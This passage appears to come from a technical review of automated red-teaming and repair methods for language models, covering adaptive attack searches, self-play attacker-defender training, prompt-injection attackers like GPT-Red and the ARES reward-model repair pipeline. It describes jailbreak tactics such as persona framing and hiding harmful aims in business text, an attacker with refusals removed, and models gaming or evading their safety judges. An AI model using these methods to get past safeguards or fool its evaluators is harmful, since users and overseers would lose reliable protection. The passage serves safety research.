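3. A network with only 2,201 weights estimates how likely each combination is to succeed and how uncertain that estimate is. The search draws a value from the resulting bell curve.
4. The combination with the highest draw goes to an attacker model, which writes the full prompt. The target answers, and the classifier Llama-Guard-2 decides whether the attack worked.
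5. The network trains on the result. The search never reuses a successful combination.

The embeddings make this feasible because one success raises the estimates for many related combinations. The search learned more slowly and succeeded less often when the embeddings came from a model that had not been trained to group texts by meaning.

A parameter λ scales the variance of the bell curves. All else being equal, reducing λ from 1 to 0.01 divides the standard deviations by ten, as in the example above. Against Llama-3-70B this had a large effect:

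| | Random choice | λ = 1 | λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 8.8% | 15.5% | 45.0% |
| Successful attacks | 876 | 1,552 | 4,500 |
| Different requests among them | 864 | 1,321 | 1,052 |
| Average similarity of those requests | 0.146 | 0.152 | 0.240 |

With λ at 0.01, the search used each successful request about four times on average. With λ at 1, it had about a third as many successes but covered more requests. The lower setting is better for quickly finding where a model is weakest, and the higher one for collecting training data. Even at λ = 0.01, the search narrowed only partially, since it kept finding new tactics.

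Some of what the network learned applied to other models. After training against the weaker Mistral-7B with a low λ, it succeeded in 25.4% of attempts against Llama-3-70B without retraining, nearly three times the rate of random choice.

### One model as attacker and defender

All of these searches attack a fixed policy. If developers then train the policy on the attacks, it may learn to resist only those attacks, and the search has to start again. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trains the attacker and the policy at the same time. Its method, Self-RedTeam, uses a single language model in both roles.

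In each round, the model first acts as the attacker and rewrites a request to make it harder to handle. It then answers the rewritten request as the defender, without access to the reasoning it produced as the attacker. A classifier called WildGuard labels whether the prompt is harmful and whether the answer is harmful or a refusal, treating these as separate labels. The defender earns reward for harmless answers, for refusing harmful prompts and for answering harmless ones. The attacker's reward for these outcomes is the exact opposite. Half of the original requests are harmless, so the attacker can also win by provoking a needless refusal, and a defender that refused everything would lose those rounds. An extra reward discourages the attacker from turning harmless requests into harmful ones or the reverse.

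Liu and colleagues compared this with training the same model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, against a fixed set of attacks. Both versions also trained on ordinary conversations to preserve their general quality. The first four rows of the table give attack success rates:

| Test | Original model | Fixed attacks | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest | 16.9% | 12.2% | 8.0% |
| WildJailbreak | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% |
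| HarmBench | 13.1% | 8.4% | 6.4% |
| DAN | 21.7% | 10.4% | 10.6% |
| Harmless XSTest prompts answered | 95.6% | 96.9% | 96.3% |

Self-play did better on three of the four attack tests and about the same on DAN, a set of role-play jailbreaks. It hardly affected how the model answered harmless prompts. Some of the gain may come from extra data, since self-play produced 50% more training samples. X-Teaming, an automated attack that plans over several turns, still succeeded 66% of the time against the self-play model, down from 76% against the original.

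Self-play had a clearer effect on the attacker. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a defender that did not change, 86.3% of its attacks used the same tactic, out of 35 known ones. With self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30% of attacks. As the defender improves, the attacker's most common attacks succeed less often, so it has to try others.

### Two models, dense rewards and a head start

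A single model that plays both attacker and defender has to learn opposite goals with the same weights. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces AdvGRPO, which instead trains two separate models with GRPO. GRPO learns from differences in reward within a group, so the attacker would learn nothing from eight failed attacks that all receive a reward of 0. AdvGRPO therefore uses dense rewards, with a GPT-4.1 judge giving partial credit between 0 and 1, so the attacker can still learn from an attack that got a slightly more detailed answer than the rest.

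The judge scores the attacker on how far the defender's answer meets the harmful objective and how well the prompt follows the attack strategy. It scores the defender for safety on harmful objectives and for helpfulness on harmless ones. The method standardises each kind of reward before combining them, because a reward that varies little would otherwise have almost no influence.

The training also follows a curriculum in which the attacker first trains alone against a frozen GPT-4.1, and then the attacker and defender take turns, with ten updates each. Without this head start, the defender wins too easily because deflecting weak attacks is easier than inventing strong ones. In an ablation with three runs per setting, removing the curriculum raised the average attack success rate on WildJailbreak from 21.8% to 32.1%. This is only moderate evidence that the curriculum helps, because the runs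 without it had a standard deviation of 16.9 points.

Training against a stronger attacker made the defender safer. The original Qwen2.5-7B failed on 85.9% of WildJailbreak's harmful prompts. That rate fell to 31.7% after training against an attacker of the same size, and to 21.2% after training against a 14-billion-parameter attacker. But the stronger attacker also made the defender more cautious, and the share of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts that it answered fell from 99.2% to 88.8%.

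In the same comparison, Self-RedTeam's defender failed on 41.1%, and it answered only 82.8% of the harmless prompts in XSTest. Liu and colleagues report 96.0% on XSTest for their own 7B model. Bullwinkel and colleagues took the 82.8% figure from a third paper, so the ranking of the two methods is uncertain.

Although AdvGRPO trains both the attacker and the defender, the attacker still settled on a few ways of framing its prompts. One method for keeping its word choice more random did not change its dominant strategy, and another was hard to tune and helped only slightly. Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect that this narrow range of attacks is why their defender remained weak on DAN, where 24% of attacks still succeeded. They suggest rewarding new strategies instead of new wording.

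### GPT-Red: one attacker, several defenders

OpenAI addressed collapse by varying the defenders. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker mainly on prompt injection, in which text that an AI agent reads, such as an email or a web page, contains instructions meant to make the agent act against its user. The attacker may edit only one such piece of text, but it can test drafts on the defender and revise them before submitting a final version. A check then rejects attacks that break the rules. The defender continues its task with the attack in place, and both models learn from the result. The defender has to finish the task, so stopping earns it little reward.

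In a controlled experiment, the team trained defenders against three kinds of attacker. The first was a frozen model that wrote attacks from a prompt, the second was a frozen model that could also test its drafts on the defender, and the third was a model that kept learning during training. The defender that faced the learning attacker improved fastest and became the most robust on held-out direct prompt injections, where the attack is in the user's own message. This supports Liu and colleagues' finding in a different setting.

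When the defender was frozen, the attacker did well against it but worse against other models, and its attacks were more likely to collapse onto a few strategies. Training with a single defender that was still learning often led to collapse too. With many defenders that resist different attacks, the attacker has to probe each one for its own weaknesses. After an early run against nine frozen defenders, attacks that worked on one often failed on the others.

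The final training run used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent production models. OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks. GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9% of attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of GPT-Red. The held-out tests are better evidence of generalisation. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of attacks and tested it on the stronger half, and also held out entire datasets and one domain, agentic coding. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each test, and 89% in the best case.

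### When the evaluator is wrong

Apart from some spot checks, these methods treat the evaluator's verdict as correct. A theorem by Liu and colleagues makes this dependence explicit. It assumes that the game reaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone. Because a refusal always scores zero, the defender can secure a score of zero by refusing everything. At equilibrium it must therefore score at least zero against the attacker's best prompt, and so against every other prompt. But the reward model assigns these scores, so the theorem does not rule out a harmful answer that the reward model scores above zero.

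Attackers learn to make the evaluator raise false alarms. In one of GPT-Red's training tasks, the defender had to avoid Unicode symbols. The attacker merely asked for a reply in Chinese, and the grading program counted the reply as a violation. Wallace and colleagues describe exploiting such edge cases as a common trick. The defender can exploit the evaluator as well. Changing language would be an easy way to evade the judge, so Bullwinkel and colleagues set the defender's reward to zero if it answers an English request mostly in a non-Latin script. Such rules only help against tricks that someone has already thought of.

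Repeated attempts make a classifier's false alarms more serious. On the HarmBench benchmark, Zymet and colleagues report that their search broke Mistral-7B on 100% of 400 harmful behaviours and Llama-3-70B on 93.4%, with up to 150 attempts at each behaviour and only one success needed. If a classifier wrongly flagged just 1% of safe answers, and its mistakes were independent, it would count 78% of behaviours as broken against a perfectly safe model (1 − 0.99^150). The classifier's true error rate may be much lower, and the searches clearly find real failures. But when a high success rate comes from many attempts, a person needs to check the answers counted as successes.

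Mehrabi and colleagues tested their search with a faulty evaluator by flipping some of its labels at random. The best rule had a success rate of 89.0% with 5% of labels flipped and 77.6% with 20% flipped. But random errors are easier to handle than systematic ones because they mostly cancel out over many attempts. If an evaluator always misjudges the same kind of answer, an adaptive search will keep returning to it, just as a policy keeps exploiting a flaw in its reward model.

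The other kind of error, a harmful answer that the evaluator accepts, is harder to notice because the search discards the prompt as a failed attack. Jiang and colleagues warn that their evaluators become less accurate as attacks grow more sophisticated. Against Claude 3.5, the evaluators counted 25% of attacks as successful, while human raters counted 39%. If the reward model used in RLHF accepts the same harmful answers, training won't remove them, and a red-teaming report won't show them. ARES targets this gap by searching for prompts on which both the policy and the reward model fail.

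Using several evaluators gives some protection. When Liu and colleagues trained a 7B model with Qwen3Guard instead of WildGuard, it did better on 8 of 11 safety measures. Their models also improved on tests that used other judges, including GPT-4o. These results are good evidence that the policy had not just learned to score well with one classifier, though they do not rule out errors that all the judges share.

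### Does TriPlay-RL's evaluator improve?

*TriPlay-RL* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trains an evaluator along with an attacker and a defender. All three start from the same Qwen3 model and take turns learning. The evaluator classifies each answer as unsafe, a plain refusal, or safe and helpful, and the defender receives −1, 0 or 1 accordingly, so it earns a higher reward for useful guidance than for refusing. Several other models vote on the answers produced during the attacks, and their votes supply the evaluator's training labels.

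The main evidence is the evaluator's accuracy on a test set of 3,000 answers:

| Size of the model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 48.2% | 56.2% |
| 8 billion | 54.9% | 64.3% |
| 14 billion | 97.0% | 98.2% |

With 3,000 test items, gains of 8 and 9 points are too large to be explained by chance in the choice of items. Even the largest model's small gain cut its errors from 90 to about 54. The evaluators therefore improved on this test, but the two smaller ones still misjudged more than a third of the answers, and their verdicts set the rewards for the other two models. Size alone seems unlikely to explain why accuracy before any training was 55% at 8 billion parameters but 97% at 14 billion. The smaller models may have had trouble with the definitions or the output format, in which case part of their gain could come from learning the conventions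 of the task.

The way Tan and colleagues built the test set limits what it can show. They had Qwen3-8B write answers to prompts from four safety benchmarks, using a template that assigned each answer to one of the three classes. They labelled every answer a second time, kept only those where both labels agreed, and had experts check the result. This removes wrong labels, but it also removes most borderline answers, where an evaluator is most likely to fail. The answers also don't come from the late rounds of training, when the attacker has trained the longest. An evaluator could therefore improve on this test set while getting worse at judging the answers it sees during training.

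The rest of the evidence does not separate the evaluator's contribution from the defender's. On JailBreakBench, the success rate of attacks against the 14B defender fell from 31.5% to 4.6%, but Tan and colleagues report no comparison run with a frozen evaluator. Their ablation stops training the defender and the evaluator together. Without that training or a penalty for repetition, the attacker lost almost all its diversity, scoring 0.004 compared with 0.588 for the full method. It beat one weak model 98.2% of the time but Llama-3.1-8B only 0.2% of the time, compared with 85.4% and 6.6% for the full method. This is strong evidence for training against a changing target, but a defender that learns under a fixed evaluator might have had the same effect.

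Tan and colleagues acknowledge that a closed loop can amplify the evaluator's errors. The panel's vote reduces this risk when its models make different mistakes, but an error that most of them share becomes a training label. To find out whether training the evaluator helps, they could run the same loop with the evaluator frozen and have people label the answers from the last round of both runs.

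## ARES: searching for prompts on which policy and reward model both fail

Red-teaming only the policy does not show which of its failures reinforcement learning would fix. If the reward model scores a harmful answer well below a refusal, training will push the policy towards refusing. If it scores the harmful answer above a refusal, the reward model needs repair first.

ARES (Adaptive Red-teaming and End-to-end System repair) tests both the policy and the reward model on every prompt. Liang and colleagues, from Stony Brook University and Amazon, released it in April 2026 and presented it at ACL that July. They argue that earlier methods either treat the reward model as a perfect evaluator or repair it in isolation, and so overlook joint failures, which they call "systemic weaknesses". Their policy is Qwen3-1.7B, which they first trained to be helpful. Their reward model has 4 billion parameters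 and is from the same Skywork-V2 series as the one Wang and colleagues searched for biases.

### How the Safety Mentor builds an attack

The attacker is a language model with 8 billion parameters called the Safety Mentor. In the main experiments it is an "abliterated" version of Qwen3-8B, which means that someone has deleted from its weights the internal direction that produces refusals (a change that also affects decisions unrelated to refusing, as Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, found). The Mentor's weights stay fixed during the search. ARES learns only which ingredients to give it, and each attack has four:

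| Component | What it sets | Categories | Two of the categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | The harmful subject | 6 | Deception and manipulation; high-stakes technical harms |
| Goal | The task for the policy | 8 | Content creation; planning and strategy |
| Persona | Who the user claims to be | 10 | Academic and research; medical and healthcare |
| Tactic | The framing that makes the request look legitimate | 12 | Education and analysis; emotional manipulation |

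This gives 6 · 8 · 10 · 12 = 5,760 combinations of categories. Each category contains several instances, such as "a penetration testing specialist" among the technical personas, and ARES draws one instance for each component. The number of distinct attacks is therefore much larger, but Liang and colleagues do not give the number of instances. Two categories are listed as goals in their published overview but as tactics in the full list, so it is not certain which version the experiments used.

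In one published example, the topic is faked video evidence, the persona is a digital forensics expert, the goal is a realistic example, and the tactic is to present the request as preparation for a courtroom demonstration. The resulting prompt reads like an ordinary question from a professional. The Mentor writes two versions of each attack, one that states the harmful aim openly and one that embeds the same aim in 100 to 200 words of routine business communication.

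For each prompt, the Mentor also supplies two responses, a harmful one that does what the prompt asks and a safe one. The prompt and responses form a triplet, which also serves as a preference pair with the safe response preferred, so the repair needs no human labelling.

The labels are right only if the safe response is the better one. A model altered not to refuse writes the safe response. It can presumably still refuse when told to, but the published instructions cover only the prompts, and Liang and colleagues report no check of the safe responses. REFORM's shampoo example showed that an automatic label can be technically safe and still teach a reward model to prefer needless refusals.

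### Which prompts pass the filter

ARES then uses Google's classifier ShieldGemma to discard prompts that are not harmful. This step matters because the judge's instructions describe every request as one the model should not comply with. If a harmless request gets through the filter, the judge may count a helpful answer as a failure, and the repair would then train the policy to refuse that request.

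*ShieldGemma* (2024) covers six kinds of harm: sexually explicit material, hate speech, dangerous content, harassment, violence and obscenity. ARES's topics are broader, and several, including financial fraud, market manipulation and corporate espionage, fit none of the six well. Unless Liang and colleagues gave the classifier wider definitions, it may have discarded good attacks on those topics. It also makes mistakes within its own categories. Its best F1 score, which combines missed harms and false alarms into one number between 0 and 1, was about 0.83 on Google's test prompts and 0.69 to 0.73 on ToxicChat, an outside dataset.

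The filter may also discard some of the most useful attacks. If it checks the version of a prompt that the Mentor has disguised, it drops any attack whose harm it fails to detect. Checking the direct version would avoid this. Liang and colleagues do not specify which version the filter checks, what cutoff they used or how many prompts it removed.

### Two tests and three types of failure

Every prompt that passes the filter goes through two tests in parallel. In the first, the policy answers the prompt, and a judge (another Qwen model) scores the answer for harm from 0 to 5. A complete refusal gets 0, a vague answer with no usable guidance gets 1, full support for the request gets 3, and instructions that a child could carry out get 5. In the second, the reward model scores the Mentor's harmful response and its safe response. This test can expose reward-model errors on text the policy would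 not currently write.

The results define three types of failure, and the type decides which repair the example feeds:

| Type | Policy's answer | Reward model's score for harmful text | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: reward model only | Safe | High | Reward model, with the Mentor's safe response preferred to its harmful one |
| B: policy only | Harmful | Low | Policy, with the prompt added to its training set |
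| C: both | Harmful | High | Reward model, with the Mentor's safe response preferred to the policy's answer; then policy, with the same prompt |

Type A failures do no immediate harm, but as the policy changes during training, it could start to write the harmful responses that the reward model fails to penalise. Adv-RM looks for errors of this kind. Ordinary RLHF can fix Type B failures, because the reward model already penalises the harmful answer. In Type C failures, the policy writes a harmful answer and the reward model fails to penalise it, so nothing in the training system corrects the policy.

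Liang and colleagues do not define a "high" score, which matters because a reward model's scores have no fixed zero. Suppose the harmful answer scores 12 and the safe one 15 on one prompt, while on another the harmful answer scores 4 and the safe one 1. A cutoff of 10 would flag only the first prompt. But reinforcement learning compares responses to the same prompt, so it would favour the safe answer on the first prompt and the harmful one on the second. The cutoff is therefore wrong on both prompts, and comparing the harmful response's score with the safe one's would get both right. Liang and colleagues probably did something like this, since they describe scoring one response "against" the other, but they then define the types by high and low scores.

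It is also unclear which harmful text decides between types B and C. The description of the test mentions only the Mentor's response, but the definition of Type C refers to the policy's own answer. Suppose the Mentor's response is blatant and scores −5, while the policy's milder but still harmful answer scores 12. If the Mentor's response decides, the failure is Type B and the reward model would never train on its mistake. If the policy's answer decides, the failure is Type C. The repair data favour the latter reading, since the rejected response in a Type C pair is the policy's own.

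### How ARES learns which components work

For the first 500 rounds ARES samples uniformly. That is about 83 attempts for each topic category and 42 for each tactic category, but it covers fewer than one in ten of the 5,760 combinations. After this warm-up, ARES picks a category for each component according to the category weights, and then an instance within it according to the instance weights. Whenever an attack succeeds, the weight w of each instance involved changes to

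w′ = min( w · (1 + 0.2 · s_judge/5 + 0.2 · min(s_RM/40, 1)), 0.15 )

where s_judge is the judge's harm score and s_RM is a score from the reward model. Take an instance with a weight of 0.05, a judge score of 5 and a reward of 20. The factor is 1 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 1.3 and the new weight is 0.065, which is below the cap of 0.15. ARES then rescales the weights in the category so that they add up to 1. The total is now 1.015, so this instance ends at about 0.064 and each of the others shrinks by about 1.5%.

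Because both scores enter the formula, joint failures get the largest increase. The rewards in this table are invented, and each row starts from a weight of 0.05:

| Failure | Judge score | Reward | Factor | Weight before rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 0 | 20 | 1.10 | 0.055 |
| Type B | 5 | −10 | 1.15 | 0.0575 |
| Type C | 5 | 20 | 1.30 | 0.065 |

The formula has an upper limit on the reward term but no lower limit. With a judge score of 2 and a reward of −30, the factor is 1 + 0.08 − 0.15 = 0.93, so a successful attack would lower the weights of its own components. Whether this happened depends on how low the reward model's scores go, and on whether s_RM is the score of the Mentor's harmful response or of the policy's answer, which Liang and colleagues don't specify. The formula also uses the raw score, so adding ten to every reward would raise every factor by 0.05, up to the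 limit of 40.

A success also raises the weight of the instance's category. If an attack about deepfakes works, ARES will choose the deception category more often and so try more attacks about phishing and misinformation too. Liang and colleagues assume that related instances tend to succeed together, and they use this second level to keep the search from settling on a few known successes. They give no formula for the category update. Using the instance formula with the same cap wouldn't make sense, because each of the six topic categories starts with a weight of 1/6 (about 0.167), so a cap of 0.15 would make ARES choose a category less often after its first success.

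The cap limits the sampling of individual instances fairly strongly. In a category with 20 equally weighted instances, one that keeps succeeding with a factor of 1.3 reaches the cap on its fifth success if no other instance succeeds in the meantime. From then on, ARES draws it about 15% of the time within its category, three times as often as at the start, and draws the other instances the rest of the time.

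The rule has two weaknesses that the cap only partly offsets. First, it rewards the number of successes rather than the success rate, because a failed attack leaves the weights unchanged. Second, a persona that gets lucky early can keep extending its lead. If two personas work equally well but one starts with twice the weight, ARES draws it twice as often and raises its weight twice as often. Zymet and colleagues' search is less prone to this because it also learns from failed attacks.

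The other weakness is that ARES keeps separate weights for the four components, so it cannot learn which ones work well together. A doctor might be a convincing persona only for health misinformation and a lawyer only for fraud. ARES could learn to favour both personas and both topics, but it would still pair doctors with fraud at the rate set by their separate weights. Zymet and colleagues' network scores whole combinations, so it can learn which pairings work. However, it has to be trained during the search, while ARES needs only a list of weights that anyone can read.

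Liang and colleagues chose the coefficient 0.2 after trying values between 0.1 and 0.3. At 0.1, the weights barely concentrated on productive areas. At 0.3, they grew so fast that the search risked collapsing onto a few attacks, even with the cap. Coefficients of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 give maximum factors of 1.2, 1.4 and 1.6 per success, so five maximal successes in a row would multiply a weight by about 2.5, 5.4 or 10.5 before the cap and rescaling. They publish no measurements for the alternatives. They conclude that adaptation itself matters more than the exact coefficient, but the experiment they cite compares only 0.2 with uniform sampling.

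### What the search found

ARES stops once it has collected 4,000 failures or made 15,000 attempts. It reached 4,000 in nine hours on eight A100 GPUs, with a discovery rate of 63.5%. If that rate is the share of attempts that exposed a failure, the search made about 6,300 attempts, or roughly 700 an hour. It used 72 GPU-hours, well under the 192 that Adv-RM uses to train a single attacker, although the two methods attack different models and collect different things.

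The rate is high partly because the target, a 1.7-billion-parameter policy trained only for helpfulness, is much easier to break than most of the models in the previous section. The rate also depends on what counts as a failure. Liang and colleagues treat only a score of 0 as safe when they measure the repaired policy. They probably used the same cutoff in the search, but they don't confirm it. With that cutoff, a vague answer that would help nobody counts as a successful attack.

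An attack's measured success rate can depend heavily on the evaluator and the cutoff. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) gave eight evaluators the same 520 answers from Llama-3 to one kind of attack, and the success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. On answers from Llama-2 and Llama-3 together, one judge with a five-point scale gave a success rate of 4.6% if scores of 3 or higher counted as success and 1.3% if only a 5 counted. Wan and colleagues recommend that red-teaming studies publish the judge's prompt, the model version and the cutoff. Liang and colleagues publish the prompt. Since they already have a score for every answer, they could easily report the discovery rate at a cutoff of 3 as well.

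A more serious omission is that the paper does not report how the 4,000 failures divide among the three types. The case for ARES depends on joint failures, but the published figures are consistent with thousands of them or very few. Before the repair, the reward model ranked 93.2% of RewardBench's safety pairs correctly, which suggests that Type B failures could be the most common, but the Mentor's prompts may be much harder for the reward model than RewardBench's.

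Even many joint failures would not show that a joint search is needed to find them. A developer could run any of the policy-only searches, collect the harmful answers and have the reward model score each one next to a safe answer. That would separate Type B from Type C with little extra work. ARES adds to the search a reward term in the update formula, which steers it towards prompts where the reward model fails too, and the Mentor's harmful responses, which can reveal Type A failures. Liang and colleagues did not run the search without the reward term. Their argument for testing the two components together is sound, but they have not shown that steering by both scores finds more joint failures than sorting the results of a policy-only search afterwards.

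### Adaptive against uniform sampling

To test the adaptive weights, Liang and colleagues repaired one system with failures from the adaptive search and another with failures from uniform sampling, then measured the repaired policies. The StrongReject and HarmBench columns give the share of harmful prompts on which the policy's answer scored 0 for harm. MMLU is a general knowledge test.

| Source of the repair data | StrongReject | HarmBench | MMLU |
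|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform search | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.56 |
| Adaptive search | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.56 |

Unsafe answers fell from 9% to 3% on StrongReject and from 12% to 5% on HarmBench, with no loss of general knowledge. These are large improvements for a change that adds almost no computation. Both benchmarks come from outside ARES, so the adaptive data helped the policy resist more than the Mentor's own style of attack. But the comparison seems to rest on a single run of each method, and both the search and the training involve chance.

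The experiment measures how useful the failures were for repair, which is what a developer cares about most, but it reveals little about the search itself. Liang and colleagues report no discovery rate for uniform sampling to compare with the 63.5%, and no measure of how varied the prompts were in either case. The adaptive search may have produced better data because it found more severe failures, more joint failures, or more failures on the topics that the two benchmarks cover.

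*CART* (2026) provides some of the missing comparison. Its red-teaming loop uses each test to help choose the next. For every model with a baseline, the loop found more failures and a higher average risk than replaying a fixed set of prompts. The benefit over ARES's baseline, uniform sampling, would probably be smaller, because uniform sampling keeps generating new prompts and is therefore a stronger baseline than a fixed set.

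### Failures outside the search

ARES sends one text prompt and examines one answer. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss failures that need a long context or images, and that they have not extended it to tool use, code generation or several agents working together. Two of its tactics, gradual escalation and persistence, would normally take several turns, but the Mentor has to fit them into a single message. ARES also isn't designed to find the strings of odd tokens that gradient-based attacks append to a prompt, because all its prompts are meant to make sense.

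Agents may be the most important omission in practice. *CART* found its largest advantage over fixed prompts in agentic tests, where the failure can lie in a tool call or a change to a file while the final answer looks harmless. ARES's judge and reward model would receive only the final answer, so extending the search to agents would require changing what both score, as well as adding new tactics.

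The taxonomy limits which single prompts ARES can find. The adaptive weights can favor some listed instances over others but cannot add new ones. For example, the judge's policy forbids help with suicide and self-harm, but the published descriptions of the six topic categories mention neither. If no instance covers these subjects, running more rounds won't reach them. Letting the Mentor propose new instances would loosen this limit. Wang and colleagues' search does something similar when it generates variations on the biases it has found.

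The judge also limits the search, because a harmful answer that it scores as 0 gets no reinforcement for being harmful. Liang and colleagues compared its labels on 100 answers with those of people and a second judge and found close agreement, but a second judge is of limited help if both miss the same harmful answers. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) reports that safety judges share a blind spot and recommends audits that do not depend on them. Tan and colleagues doubt that a fixed evaluator stays reliable in the long run. ARES's judge is fixed, and in the main experiments it belongs to the same Qwen family as the Mentor, the policy and the reward model's base model, which makes shared errors more likely.

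Finally, every search begins with a harmful topic and treats refusal as the right answer. ARES would therefore not have found the flattery in ChatGPT, where the requests were ordinary and the harm came from how the model answered them. It also doesn't look for cases where the policy refuses a harmless request and the reward model gives the refusal a high score, although both components fail there too. Finding those cases would require a second set of topics that are harmless but sensitive, and a judge that counts needless refusals as failures.

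## ARES: repairing the reward model, then the policy

The search gives ARES 4,000 failures, sorted by whether the policy, the reward model or both were at fault. ARES first uses them to correct the reward model and then trains the policy against the corrected version. Liang and colleagues report that the first stage took 2.5 hours and the second took 1.5, compared with nine hours for the search on the same eight GPUs.

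### New preference pairs for the reward model

The first stage fine-tunes the Skywork reward model with the usual Bradley–Terry loss. The new preference pairs come from the failures in which the reward model overrated harmful text (types A and C), and the Mentor's safe response is always the preferred one.

ARES leaves policy-only failures (Type B) out of this stage because training on them would barely change the reward model. Suppose the reward model scores a harmful answer 12 and the safe one 10. It then predicts only a 12% chance that people prefer the safe answer, and the loss is 2.13. In a Type B failure, the harmful answer might score 4 and the safe one 10, so the predicted chance is already 99.8% and the loss is about 0.002.

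Training on these pairs alone would be risky because, if nearly every preferred response declines to help, the reward model can reduce its loss by scoring refusals higher for any request. Pathmanathan and Huang also found that a reward model fine-tuned only on their new pairs did barely better than guessing on ordinary pairs. ARES therefore mixes in HelpSteer2, which contains general requests with human-rated answers, and FalseReject, which contains harmless requests that sound dangerous.

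To produce the 16,000 prompts in *FalseReject*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) had one language model write prompts that look unsafe and another assess whether they really are. They kept a prompt only if at least one of several models refused it and it passed a final check for harmlessness. Each answer in the training set distinguishes the safe reading of the request from the unsafe one, responds to the safe reading in detail and explains the concern about the unsafe one.

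Zhang and colleagues added 1,300 of these examples to the ordinary fine-tuning data for Llama-3-8B. The share of harmless prompts that received a useful answer rose from 57% to 99% on FalseReject's own test, and from 45% to 65% on the hard part of OR-Bench, a benchmark from another team. Safety scores stayed level or rose slightly. The OR-Bench result better shows how far the benefit extends, because its prompts come from a different process.

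FalseReject has only one answer per prompt, but a preference pair needs two. Liang and colleagues don't explain where the second answer comes from, though a refusal would be the natural choice for the rejected response. They also don't give the proportions of the mixture.

### Training the policy against the repaired model

The second stage trains the policy on the prompts where it failed (types B and C), again with HelpSteer2 and FalseReject. The policy writes four responses to each prompt, and the repaired reward model scores them. Dr. GRPO then updates the policy, making responses that score above the average of the four more likely and those below it less likely. Like GRPO, it subtracts this average from each score, but it does not divide the result by the scores' standard deviation.

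The table uses invented rewards to show what this does to a joint failure:

| Response | Reward before repair | Minus average | Reward after repair | Minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed harmful answer | 12 | +2 | −2 | −7 |
| Vague harmful answer | 11 | +1 | 3 | −2 |
| Plain refusal | 9 | −1 | 9 | +4 |
| Refusal with a safe alternative | 8 | −2 | 10 | +5 |

Training on this prompt with the original reward model would make the policy more harmful, and finding and training on more prompts like it would only make things worse while the reward model still scored the answers wrongly. Liang and colleagues therefore argue for repairing the reward model first.

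Even a correct reward model can reinforce refusals only if the policy produces some. If the policy refused a given attack 28% of the time, all four responses would be harmful in about 27% of groups (0.72⁴), and training on those groups could only favour the least bad response. Repeated visits to a prompt give the policy more chances to refuse. The number of visits is unclear, because Liang and colleagues mention a single pass over the data when describing the running time but list two passes among the training settings.

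Liang and colleagues removed each of the two ordinary datasets in turn to see what it contributes. StrongReject again measures the share of harmful prompts for which the policy's answer got a harm score of 0. XSTest measures the share of harmless prompts the policy wrongly refused.

| Repair data | StrongReject | XSTest wrong refusals | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full mixture | 0.97 | 0.10 | 0.56 |
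| Without HelpSteer2 | 0.96 | 0.14 | 0.51 |
| Without FalseReject | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.54 |

Removing FalseReject cut unsafe answers from 3% to 1% but almost doubled wrong refusals. That is a bad tradeoff for most uses, so the result supports including the dataset. The ablation does not separate FalseReject's effect on the reward model from its effect on the policy, so it isn't clear at which stage the dataset matters more.

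The MMLU results are harder to interpret. HelpSteer2 seems to protect general knowledge here, but earlier helpfulness training on HelpSteer2 alone lowered the policy's MMLU score from 0.57 to 0.48. A short reinforcement learning run is unlikely to erase that much knowledge, so changes in how the model formats its answers may explain part of the change in scores.

### Results against general safety data

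Liang and colleagues compare ARES with two other versions of the policy. One had only the helpfulness training (initial RLHF). The other had that training and then the same two-stage repair as ARES, but with 10,800 preference pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, an existing general safety dataset, instead of the failures from the search. The last column shows ARES repeated with a different Mentor model.

| Benchmark | Original | Initial RLHF | PKU data | ARES | ARES, Ministral Mentor |
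|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RedTeam, safe | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.67 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| StrongReject, safe | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| HarmBench, safe | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, safe | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| XSTest, wrong refusals | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| MMLU | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
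| TruthfulQA | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| AlpacaEval win rate | 49.2 | 52.0 | 50.9 | 51.8 | 51.5 |

Unsafe answers on HarmBench fell from 25% after initial RLHF to 5% with ARES and to 12% with the PKU data. ARES used fewer than half as many safety examples as the PKU data, and it reached a safety score of 0.91 with just 2,000 samples. The policy's other abilities ended close to the original model's. It wrongly refused slightly more harmless prompts than after initial RLHF, but no more than the original model did. The result held when a Ministral model was used as the attacker, so it does not depend on one particular attacker.

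Both versions went through both stages, so the comparison with the PKU data shows the value of using failures collected from the system being repaired. It does not show how much repairing the reward model helps.

Oddly, the version trained on PKU-SafeRLHF did much worse than ARES on PKU-SafeRLHF's own test. The scoring may partly explain this, because only a complete refusal gets a 0. Preferred answers in a general safety dataset can discuss a request without helping anyone do harm, and some of these answers would get a 1 under the judge's instructions. A policy that learned to write them would look less safe than one that learned to refuse.

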